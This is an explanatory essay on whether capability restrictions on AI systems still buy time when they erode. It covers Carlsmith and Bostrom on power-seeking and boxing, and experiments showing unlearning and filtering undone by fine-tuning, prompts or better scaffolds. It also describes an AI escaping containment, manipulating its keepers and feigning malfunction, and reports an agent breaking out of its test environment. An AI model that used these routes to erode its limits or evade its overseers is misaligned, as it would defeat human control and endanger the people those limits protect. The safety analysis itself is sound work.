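# Does restricting an AI system's capabilities still buy time if the limits are known to erode?

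## What it means to restrict an AI system and to buy time by doing so

A capability restriction is a deliberate limit on what an AI system can do. Developers restrict a system by choosing what to train it on, which tools to connect it to, whether it keeps learning after release, and who may use it. They do this because they fear that people will misuse the system, for instance to break into computers, or that the system will act against the wishes of those who run it. These limits tend to erode as users find workarounds, tools improve, and systems regain knowledge that was left out of their training. Researchers disagree about whether a limit is still worth imposing when everyone expects it to weaken, especially if the system itself might be working against it.

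### Power-seeking and the three levers

Worry about a system's own conduct centres on power-seeking, which means trying to gain or keep influence in ways its designers did not intend. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid. It is meant to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. That failure is harmful, but the harm does not spread. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith argues that a system which makes plans and understands how the world works will by default have reasons to do such things, since power helps with almost any objective. A rudimentary version appeared when OpenAI trained two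 teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, yet the players learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the arena.

Carlsmith presents this as a hypothesis about how trained systems will behave. Training might well produce systems that never consider such plans. He also answers the objection that most people are not especially power-hungry. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, he notes, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Whether an agent seeks power therefore depends on what it wants, what it can do and its situation, and designers can try to influence all three.

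Carlsmith describes three levers. Controlling objectives means shaping what the system pursues, which is the focus of most alignment research. This is hard partly because developers usually have to train towards a stand-in for what they really want. For example, a system rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Controlling circumstances means arranging the system's options and incentives, much as an employer pays a contractor for the work but withholds the password to the company's bank account. Controlling capabilities means limiting how able the system is. People can more easily predict and correct a less capable system. Such a system would also have a harder time gaining and keeping power, which gives it more reason to cooperate and accept what people offer. The levers interact, since a contractor who is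 good enough at hacking can get into the account without the password.

Carlsmith counts a computer's lack of internet access as part of an AI's circumstances rather than its capabilities. Carlsmith's later essay, *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), treats an AI's options as the joint product of its capabilities and its environment. The boundary between the two is less important than it looks, because a developer can limit what a system can do by withholding either a network connection or knowledge. Capability restriction in the broad sense covers both.

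### Specialization, improvement and scale

Carlsmith discusses limits on capabilities themselves under three headings, one of which is specialization, or building systems that are competent in one field and little else. A system skilled at a particular kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, looks much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. But flexible workers are valuable, several narrow systems working together can amount to a general agent, and the most efficient way to build a specialist may be to train a generalist first and specialize it afterwards. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, acquired its broad abilities by predicting text, and developers then tuned it for tasks such as coding. A narrow system can also be dangerous if its skill is breaking into computers.

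His next heading, preventing problematic improvements, covers what a system learns while in use. A person who learns how to hack into bank accounts becomes more likely to consider plans that involve it, and the same could be true of an AI system. Developers can more easily control what a system learns if its weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds, stay fixed after training. But customers want systems that learn on the job and remember earlier events, and it is hard to foresee what abilities such systems will develop.

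A safety strategy that depends on keeping capability low has a general problem with scaling. Developers have strong incentives to make their most advanced systems more capable, so the strategy risks becoming obsolete. Carlsmith asks whether success at one level of capability can lead to a different strategy that works at the next, for example by having limited and reasonably safe systems help with research on safer successors. He does not conclude that strategies based on low capability are useless, but he adds that this approach might fail because the limited systems may have no adequate plan to offer. This is an argument about buying time, because it makes the value of a limit depend on what people get done before the limit fails.

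### The kinds of restriction in use

The most thorough restriction is narrow training. Systems that predict the shapes of proteins or forecast the weather cannot write a phishing email, because nobody trained them on anything similar. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give these as examples of older, task-specific AI, which general-purpose models have largely displaced.

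With a general-purpose model, developers can instead leave out or remove particular knowledge. They may filter the training data or apply "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a topic. When Anthropic announced its coding model Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it reported a similar effort, having experimented during training with selectively reducing the model's cyber capabilities. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the model as better in general than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and about level with it on cyber tasks. A working restriction would produce this pattern, but measuring how much the effort contributed would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without it.

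Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish between suppressing an ability and removing it, which affects how long a limit lasts. Training a model to refuse certain requests mostly suppresses an ability, and someone who knows how can still bring it out. Filtering and unlearning are meant to remove the ability, but several experiments have found traces of supposedly unlearned material that later re-emerge. Current tests often cannot distinguish a hidden ability from an absent one.

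A developer can also freeze a model's weights at release and start every session with no memory of earlier ones. This can give up a lot of performance. When Anthropic let Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, keep notes in files while playing the card game Slay the Spire, the notes improved its performance three times as much as they improved that of the weaker Opus 4.8. The weights did not change in that trial, so freezing them without also banning lasting memory restricts a system only partly.

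Other limits are set outside the model. A company may let an AI assistant read its invoices but not connect it to the bank, so that no trick in the wording of an invoice can make the assistant send money. For sensitive tools like a bank connection, Siddiqui and colleagues favour controls in the surrounding system over those in the model, because fixed access rules can sometimes give guarantees, whereas training only changes how likely a behaviour is.

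Finally, developers can restrict who uses a system. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its own cyber-capable models.

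### Bostrom's older list

Much of the vocabulary here comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom divides the ways of controlling an advanced AI into motivation selection, which shapes the AI's goals, and capability control, which works by "restricting what the AI can do", in the EA Forum's definition. John Danaher summarised the capability control methods for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

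Boxing cuts the system off from the world. Physical boxing can go as far as a metal cage that blocks radio waves. Informational boxing limits what the system can communicate, in the extreme case to yes-or-no answers over a teletype. Bostrom doubts informational boxing because somebody has to read the answers, and a clever system could manipulate that person. Withholding tools and network access is a mild, common form of boxing.

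Stunting makes the system itself weaker, through slow hardware, little memory or data limited to a narrow subject such as peptide chemistry. Narrow training, omitted knowledge and the ban on lasting memory are all forms of stunting. Bostrom sees a dilemma in that a system stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little may overcome its limits. He also warns that a sufficiently intelligent system might infer a lot from data that looks harmless.

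Tripwires detect warning signs rather than limit what the system can do. Operators watch for escape attempts, sudden gains in ability, or suspicious changes in the system's internal processing, and shut the project down if they see any. Bostrom thinks tripwires are useful during development, but he expects impatient developers to undermine them if they go off too often.

He also counts incentive methods as capability control, though they fit better under Carlsmith's "circumstances". In one design, the AI values only tokens, which are secret strings of numbers that its keepers hand over one at a time. The first token is worth 99 per cent of all the satisfaction the AI could ever have, the second is worth 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. If defecting always carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token and cooperating carries less than a 1 per cent risk, the AI does better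 to cooperate. It might still take dangerous precautions to protect its supply if it came to distrust its keepers or to fear that somebody would replace them.

Restricting access to chosen users has no clear counterpart on this list. Bostrom was concerned with danger from the system, not from its customers.

### A running example

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write and repair software. The developers filtered security expertise out of its training data, so it knows how to fix a slow database query but not how to exploit a security flaw. Its weights don't change, and it works on a machine with no network access, with engineers carrying code in and out. The dangerous capability is breaking into other computers, which the agent might do because an employee asks it to or because it is pursuing a goal of its own.

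### Erosion, half-life and time bought

Erosion is the gradual loss of a restriction's effect while the restriction is formally still in place. The security filter erodes if engineers keep pasting security manuals into the agent's working files, because the agent then has plenty of security knowledge in daily use, though under company policy it should have none. If the company instead decides to connect the agent to the internet, it has repealed a restriction.

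The half-life of a limit is the time in which it loses half of its protective effect. To use the term one needs a measure of that effect. Suppose an unrestricted twin of the agent solves 80 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and the restricted agent solves 20 per cent. The protective effect is then 60 percentage points. If better tools and added documents bring the restricted agent up to 50 per cent after six months, half the effect is gone and the half-life is six months. Should the decline go on at the same proportional rate, the effect left after *t* months is

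E(t) = E₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where E₀ is the starting effect and *h* the half-life. So 15 points remain after a year and 7.5 after eighteen months. Real limits need not decline so smoothly. Some hold for a long while and then fail in an afternoon, and for those a half-life is a poor description.

Time bought is how much later a dangerous capability becomes usable than it would have without the restriction. It is not the same as the half-life. Say that the agent becomes dangerous once it solves 65 per cent of the tasks, and that the unrestricted twin would have been dangerous from the first day. The restriction then protects until its effect has shrunk to 15 points, and the time bought is

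T = h × log₂(E₀/E*)

with E* for the effect that remains when the danger point arrives. Here that is 6 × log₂(60/15), or twelve months. If the danger point lies at 35 per cent, the same restriction with the same half-life buys only about two and a half months. A slow rate of erosion is little comfort when the system starts close to the line.

The time a restriction buys depends on when the unrestricted twin would have succeeded, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent first manages to break into a well-defended server eighteen months after release. If the twin could have done it on release day, the restriction bought eighteen months, but if the twin would also have needed fifteen months of improving tools, it bought only three. A limit on something the system could not have done anyway buys no time, however long it lasts.

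The time a restriction buys also depends on other developers. If a competitor releases an equally able model without restrictions after six months, the company has delayed the danger from its own agent by eighteen months but the danger to the server's owner by only six. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, also says that an uncontrolled AI can overtake a controlled one as soon as somebody else is less careful.

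### Three claims that are often run together

People who defend imperfect limits may be claiming any of several things. Anthropic, writing about the safeguards on Fable 5, concedes that it probably cannot rule out every general method of bypassing them. It says it aims to make any that remain so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely. This aim combines delay, cost and a second line of defence through detection, and each needs its own evidence.

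A limit buys time if danger arrives later than it would have without the limit. According to the reading-group post, boxing, stunting and tripwires "just stall a superintelligence". The post compares them to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for better solutions. Carlsmith takes a related view of restraining AI development as a whole in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), arguing that even limited or temporary success can make a significant difference.

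A limit can make misbehaviour less attractive to an AI without buying any time. Carlsmith describes an AI as going rogue when its best option for doing so looks better to it than its best option for behaving. Without network access, the software agent would have to hide an attack in code that an engineer then carries out of the room, and the engineer might notice. The attack is still possible but less likely to succeed, even if a competitor's unrestricted model has already made the general danger arrive sooner.

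A limit adds a layer of protection when combined with other controls. A program that monitors the agent's output will miss some attacks, but an agent that never learned about security has fewer attacks to try. Siddiqui and colleagues argue for stacking controls in this way because each one is imperfect. Stacking helps less when a single event can defeat several layers. A thief who copies the weights onto another machine escapes both the network ban and the monitor, but still has a model that never learned the security material.

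The opponents are thinking of a strategic agent, meaning an AI system that makes plans, models its overseers and can account for their response when it chooses its actions. They hold that a limit known to erode is worthless against such an agent, because the agent can plan around the limit or wait for it to fail and, in Bostrom's words about a bottled genie, "sooner or later, it will out".

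## How a limit wears away through tools, added information and further training

Restrictions erode in several ways. Developers and users build better software around the model, and the system can improve that software itself. Someone can also train the missing knowledge back into the model or paste it into the conversation. This can take as little as a single document or as much as weeks of computing, and a restriction that withstands one method well can fail against another on the first day.

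### Better software around the same model

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers get it to carry out tasks by putting it inside a scaffold (also called a harness), software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. The scaffold lets the system do more without changing the model's weights. Anyone with access to the model can write or download a scaffold, so the developer who restricts a model does not control how good its scaffolds become.

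Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed an early generation of such improvements, along with prompting methods and light extra training, and called them all post-training enhancements. Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because five points on a mathematics test may be worth more than five on a quiz. They therefore asked how much more computing power a developer would have to spend on training to get the same result without the enhancement. If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches some score with the enhancement, and an unenhanced model would need C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is

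CEG = C′ / C

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters (another name for weights) that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It then outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computing to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests is therefore more than 20. The extra training used about 0.1 per cent of the computing used to train the original model.

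Most enhancements in the review had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Their one-time cost was typically below 1 per cent of the original training cost. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain above 9 on many tests without any training, though each answer then took about ten times as much computing. Many organisations that could not afford to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million in computing, could afford improvements like these.

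Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results, and many of their figures are lower bounds. The gains also depend on the task. Training a model on examples of people following instructions produced a more than 3,900-fold gain on that skill and none on many standard language tests. Current models already come with tools and step-by-step reasoning, so the old factors are a poor guide to how much is left to gain. Davidson and colleagues also advise anyone who judges a model safe at release to leave a margin for later enhancements, and that advice is less dated than the figures.

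More recently, for *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the American consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models attack a defended corporate network. Each model controlled one machine and issued commands without any scaffold. The firm averaged each model's scores for finding software flaws and for how far it got through an intrusion. Claude Mythos came first with 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. But Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when the firm gave it an attack harness.

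It is unclear how much ability the harness added, because Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet 5 with the harness. Sonnet 5 alone had scored 27 for intrusion and zero for finding flaws, compared with 86 and 74 for Mythos. A harness could plausibly keep a model on course through a long intrusion. It would be much more surprising if it also helped a model that scored zero find unknown flaws, and Booz Allen does not say whether it did. The firm also has a commercial interest in the subject. It released a product for disrupting AI attackers alongside the results, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. In October, Booz Allen extended the ranking to 30 models in its *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), again testing them without a scaffold.

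Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), similarly writes that a capable harness around mid-tier models can achieve results comparable to those of top-tier models. It cites public cybersecurity benchmarks rather than an experiment of its own, and it consulted several companies that make such harnesses. This gives Booz Allen's claim some support but does not replicate its result.

Researchers have measured the effect more carefully in ordinary programming, where they disagree about its size. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one scaffold and 34 per cent in another, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites evidence of a smaller effect. On one benchmark it cites, switching among five scaffolds moved the score by 4.9 points, while switching among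 twelve models moved it by 16.8. It also cites a scaffold that scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 per cent with a full one, so part of what looks like a gain from better software is recovery from a poor set-up. This still matters to a developer who relies on a restriction, because a poor set-up in the developer's own tests makes the restriction look stronger than it is.

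Scaffolds also seem to help some models more than others. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects figures in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent depending on the scaffold, while the stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also reports that the choice of scaffold matters less for stronger models on software repair, and suggests that very weak models cannot use a complex scaffold. A restricted model that is still generally competent would then have the most to gain. However, the pattern may depend on the task. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of ten models in which scaffolds helped the stronger ones more on open-ended work, and breaking into a network is more like open-ended work than like repairing a known fault.

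### A system that improves its own scaffold

Scaffolds are computer programs, which AI systems can write. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code whenever it can prove the change would help. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

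The first agent was deliberately simple, consisting only of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with frozen weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round, a program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its earlier attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. Any new version that could still edit code went into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a later version might build on it.

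After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Many of the improvements were routine engineering. For example, the agent gained a way to replace one passage in a file rather than the whole file, and it began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

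The first agent was very basic, so part of this rise was only catching up with what human engineers already knew. The best agent roughly matched the strongest human-designed open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. But the improvements carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19 per cent of the tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one. Someone who has paid for one long search can therefore use the result on later models at little further cost.

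In this experiment, the AI itself eroded the limit, which means that freezing a system's weights does not keep its abilities fixed if the system can edit the software around them. The experiment is not evidence that systems will improve themselves against their overseers' wishes, because the AI acted at the researchers' request, on their budget and in isolated environments with time limits.

Later projects give agents more freedom in when and how they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task instead of in a separate search beforehand. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system in which the agent can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, with gains in several fields.

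### Training the knowledge back in

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a small body of chosen text. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. The developer of a closed model can fine-tune it, as can customers to whom the developer offers fine-tuning and anyone who steals the weights.

Early methods of removing knowledge held up badly against further training. In RMU, a widely used form of unlearning, developers train a finished model so that its internal processing of a forbidden topic turns into noise while its processing of other topics stays much the same. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning could consistently undo the existing safeguards for open-weight models within several hundred steps or fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of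 text.) One explanation is that late training only suppresses an ability without removing it, so a little more training can restore it.

Fine-tuning can also remove this kind of safeguard by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, another method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to the forbidden subject. A company that fine-tuned its software agent on its own documentation could lose such a safeguard in the same way.

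O'Brien and colleagues then tried keeping the knowledge out from the start. They filtered out documents with terms related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). To test whether the models could relearn the missing subject, they fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about it, which took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models still resisted relearning it when the experiment ended, making them more than ten times as durable as models with the best safeguards added later.

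This experiment does not show how much further training would defeat the limit. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since an attacker who can run a hundred can usually run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, that these filtered models can lose their advantage in short fine-tuning runs, so the resistance measured in the original experiment is not a guaranteed minimum.

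### Deleting knowledge from a known place

Siddiqui and colleagues point out that developers who filter training data would have to identify almost every relevant document to be sure of removing an ability. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to make labelling mistakes less harmful. They reserved parts of a small model (254 million parameters) for biology. During training on Wikipedia, articles labelled as biology could change only those parts, which the researchers later set to zero. What the model learns from unlabelled biology tends to collect in the reserved parts too, so setting them to zero also removes much of it.

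It took 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the model back to the level of one that had never lost the subject. The figure was also 92 million with a strict filter that removed neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, 85 million with a weaker filter, and only 13 million after RMU.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put the restricted knowledge into removable modules, including one for virology and one for cybersecurity. A company could switch a module on for approved customers and leave it out for everyone else. With a module removed, their models, which had up to 5 billion parameters, resisted retraining about as well as filtered models did. But the retraining used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect that more would bring back some of the ability.

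Developers can also train a model against a subject during its initial training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training text, then used some of them at regular intervals to train the model to predict medical text poorly. Undoing this in a model of about a billion parameters took 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, compared with 0.10 million (roughly the length of a book) for filtering alone and 0.15 million for RMU.

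These figures appear to conflict with the earlier ones. Shilov and colleagues found filtering about seven times as durable as RMU, whereas Glarou and Jaggi found it slightly less durable than RMU and undid it with about a thousandth as many tokens as Shilov's team needed. Both teams stopped counting when the model predicted text on the subject as well as an unfiltered model did, but they set different targets. Glarou and Jaggi trained on educational web pages and tested on medical papers. An unfiltered model trained on web pages is probably not very good at predicting medical papers, so the filtered one needs little further training to match it. O'Brien and colleagues instead measured whether the model could answer questions on specific facts. A token count therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

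It is also uncertain whether limits last longer in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. This factor, a compute-equivalent gain in reverse, grew with model size. For filtering whole documents it was only about 30. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering did not rise as models grew from 113 million parameters to about a billion. In the half-life formula, a larger model may start with a bigger protective effect, E₀, without losing it any more slowly. Glarou and Jaggi's own method did become more durable with size, as the number of tokens needed to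 undo it rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million. Commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments, so applying either trend to them requires a long extrapolation.

### Putting the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model doesn't need retraining if someone can give it the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. The user needs the right document, but no technical skill or access to the weights. A developer can have the same effect by connecting the model to a search engine, so that it can find the document itself.

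The experiment tested little more than whether the models could understand a paragraph, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract. Planning an intrusion from a security manual takes practice and judgment as well as facts, and a model that never saw the subject in training may use the manual clumsily. O'Brien and colleagues also note that when a search engine can supply the information, a person could have found it without the model. That matters less when the worry is a system acting on its own, because no person needs to look anything up.

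Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model can sometimes work out harmful information from harmless data, so it may not need the document. Bostrom had a similar fear about his stunted systems. None of the retraining or open-book experiments measured how often this happens.

### Why one limit holds and fails at the same time

Filtering the training data leaves a gap in the knowledge stored in a model's weights, and an attacker has to train the model on a lot of text to fill that gap permanently. But filtering doesn't stop the model from using information in its prompt. Circuit breaking interferes with the processing of a subject wherever the information comes from, so models protected this way failed to answer even when the abstract was in the prompt. However, a little fine-tuning removes the interference.

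Combining the two therefore makes sense, and O'Brien and colleagues found that models with both defences resisted several kinds of attack better than models with only one. But none of the defences held when they fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts.

Limits on behaviour are just as uneven. In Booz Allen's tests, one OpenAI model refused to carry out a stealthy attack, but a related model tuned for cybersecurity did it. By October, every American provider in Booz Allen's ranking restricted autonomous attacks in some way, but models that refused to attack would still help find the weakness that makes an attack possible.

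The time a restriction buys therefore depends on its weakest side. Suppose there are several ways around it, and each would bring the system to the danger point by itself after a time T₁, T₂ and so on. Then

T ≤ min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

A limit can buy less time than the fastest single route around it would take, because gains from different routes add up. The software agent from the running example solves 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and becomes dangerous at 65. Suppose a better scaffold would add 25 points and pasting in security manuals would add another 25. Either one alone would bring the agent to 45 per cent, well below the 65 per cent threshold. Together they would bring it to 70, if the gains simply add, so a developer who had tested them only one at a time would have wrongly concluded that the agent was safe.

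### From effort to time

These experiments measured steps, tokens, computing or points on a test, and none measured a half-life. Converting those measures into months requires knowing when somebody will make the effort. Retraining itself can be quick. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues took less than a day, so most of the time such a restriction buys is the wait until someone with the weights, the right text and a motive decides to try. That wait could last years for an obscure model but only days for a popular one. A half-life best suits erosion through scaffolds, which improve more steadily because people build them for ordinary commercial reasons. To measure it, researchers would have to test the same restricted model and its unrestricted counterpart every few months with the best scaffold then available.

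| Route | Who erodes the limit | Effort and effect in tests | What is known of the half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better scaffold | Developer or user | Often no training; gaps of about 5 to 48 points between scaffolds for the same model | No measurement; the figures compare scaffolds, not dates |
| Scaffold that the AI rewrites | The AI, at a developer's request | 80 rounds in about two weeks; from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench | No measurement; a single run from a bare start |
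| Retraining after unlearning | Anyone with the weights | Several hundred steps or fewer; 0.15 million tokens for Glarou and Jaggi, 13 million for Shilov and colleagues | No measurement; short once someone tries |
| Retraining after document filtering | Anyone with the weights | 0.10 million tokens for Glarou and Jaggi; more than 305 million for O'Brien and colleagues | No measurement; one attack ended after 17 hours without success |
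| Retraining after deleting localized knowledge | Anyone with the weights | 92 million tokens for Shilov and colleagues; Roland and colleagues tried only 0.5 million | No measurement |
| Retraining after suppression during training | Anyone with the weights | 2.09 million tokens at about a billion parameters | No measurement |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Developer or customer, by accident | Quickly undid circuit breaking but not filtering | No measurement |
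| Information in the prompt | User, developer, or an AI with a search tool | One relevant document | No measurement; for simple facts the limit fails as soon as the document arrives |

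## The argument that limits are worthless against a strategic agent

Engineers and customers often erode a limit without meaning to, by improving a scaffold or pasting in a manual. A strategic agent could look for such openings on purpose. The case for calling limits worthless against an agent like that runs roughly as follows:

1. When a limit closes one route to a goal, a capable agent searches for another.
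2. Some of the remaining routes are ones that people could neither foresee nor recognise.
3. The limit therefore fails sooner or later.
4. A limit that is going to fail gives false confidence to the people who rely on it.

The steps in this argument come from different writers, not all of whom accept its conclusion. Carlsmith, for example, thinks superhuman routes are the main obstacle to restricting an AI's options but still considers limits on capability important.

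### Searching for the route left open

The idea that an agent will find a way around whatever its designers forbid goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Nearest unblocked strategy* applies it to goals, using the example of an AI that is asked to make people happy and settles on giving them heroin. If the designers add a penalty for giving heroin, the plan the AI now ranks highest is likely to be very similar, such as giving another drug that has the same effect but isn't covered by the penalty. Each time the AI becomes able to consider more plans, the designers need another patch. Similarly, when a legislature bans a profitable scheme, businesses sometimes move to the nearest one that is still legal.

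This problem arises only under three conditions. First, the AI must choose its actions by their consequences, or search for plans in some similar way. Second, the field must be too complicated for the designers to list every plan similar to the one they forbid. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that somebody who forbids the centre square can check all the others and confirm that none is a substitute. Third, the AI must not fully understand what the designers value, since otherwise they could tell it to avoid bad plans.

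Breaking into computers is complicated enough to leave a software agent other routes. Even without network access, it could hide an attack in the code it hands over. A penalty makes one plan less attractive but leaves the agent's abilities intact. A capability restriction, such as filtering security expertise out of the training data, weakens many related plans at once, because the agent needs that expertise to write the hidden attack too. The agent can still search for other plans, but it finds fewer that work, and those may be riskier for it.

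*Nearest unblocked strategy* itself recommends a kind of limit, in which an AI may take only approved kinds of action, instead of any action not on a list of forbidden ones. The company could let its agent edit two named folders and run the test suite, and nothing else. Code in an approved folder can still do harm, but this remedy means that the argument from search counts much more heavily against lists of prohibitions than against limits in general.

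### Routes that people cannot foresee

Carlsmith uses the term "superhuman strategies" for plans to seek power that humans could not have come up with, or could not recognise as a problem while an AI was carrying them out. Developers can't block a plan in advance if nobody can think of it, and a human reviewer can't stop one that looks harmless. Carlsmith says this is the main reason alignment researchers have traditionally been sceptical of boxing.

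An engineer who never imagined a certain attack might still recognise it on sight. Carlsmith points out that recognising misconduct as it happens is substantially easier than finding and closing every opening beforehand. For a defender, an AI's worst plans are those that people can neither predict nor recognise.

*Strong uncontainability* illustrates such plans with a person from the tenth century who wants to cool a house. They might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but they would not think of an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, they would not expect the machine to cool anything, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an agent with this kind of advantage can win with options people "didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand".

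The people of the two periods are biologically the same, and *Strong uncontainability* treats this as a reason for worry, since a difference in knowledge alone made one side unpredictable to the other. The example also offers some support for restrictions. A modern engineer can design an air conditioner thanks to centuries of other people's experiments. Developers withhold that kind of knowledge when they filter training data, though a very capable system might infer some of it.

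An agent may also be unpredictable in one field and not in another. Human psychology is complicated, and people keep discovering surprising ways to exploit it. Chemistry is much better understood, so chemists can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. A good restriction would therefore keep the agent away from fields where many strategies remain undiscovered, for example by allowing it so little communication that it has hardly any chance to manipulate anyone. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence that such a sandbox would hold, under ideal conditions, is nearer to 20 per cent or 80.

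This argument is most convincing for systems far beyond human ability. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs Bostrom's book as a map of premises and conclusions. In that reconstruction, capability control is unreliable for superintelligent systems because they will probably see ways to manipulate the world that people miss. A system of roughly human ability has fewer such options. Carlsmith notes that if people can detect all the plans that a weaker system might pursue, superhuman strategies are no longer a problem.

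But weaker systems can still do harm because their abilities are uneven. An agent that plans worse than an ordinary project manager might still find software flaws that no engineer would spot. A defender can also lose to an attacker of equal skill. Carlsmith, crediting a discussion with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, imagines two equally skilled robbers, one guarding a painting in a museum and the other trying to steal it. The guard could have thought of any one of the thief's plans, but there are far too many to block, and most look innocent until it is too late. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, reports that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models left its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models.

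### How soon is "sooner or later"?

In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom says nobody should be confident of keeping a superintelligent genie in its bottle "forever", and that sooner or later it will get out. He argues that a secure software environment may have a bug, and human hackers find bugs all the time. Unplugging the network cable is no guarantee either, because hackers get past such gaps by persuading employees to give away their account details. An AI might also pretend to malfunction and then manipulate the programmers who examine it, or provide the design for a useful technology with a side effect that it had planned.

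People who defend eroding limits can agree with all of this, because they already expect the limit to fail and dispute only when. A restriction that fails tonight and one that fails in three years both fail sooner or later, but only the second gives researchers time to do anything. In the earlier formula, Bostrom's remark implies only that the time bought, T, is finite. To show that the restriction is worthless, one has to argue that T is close to zero or that nobody will use the time well.

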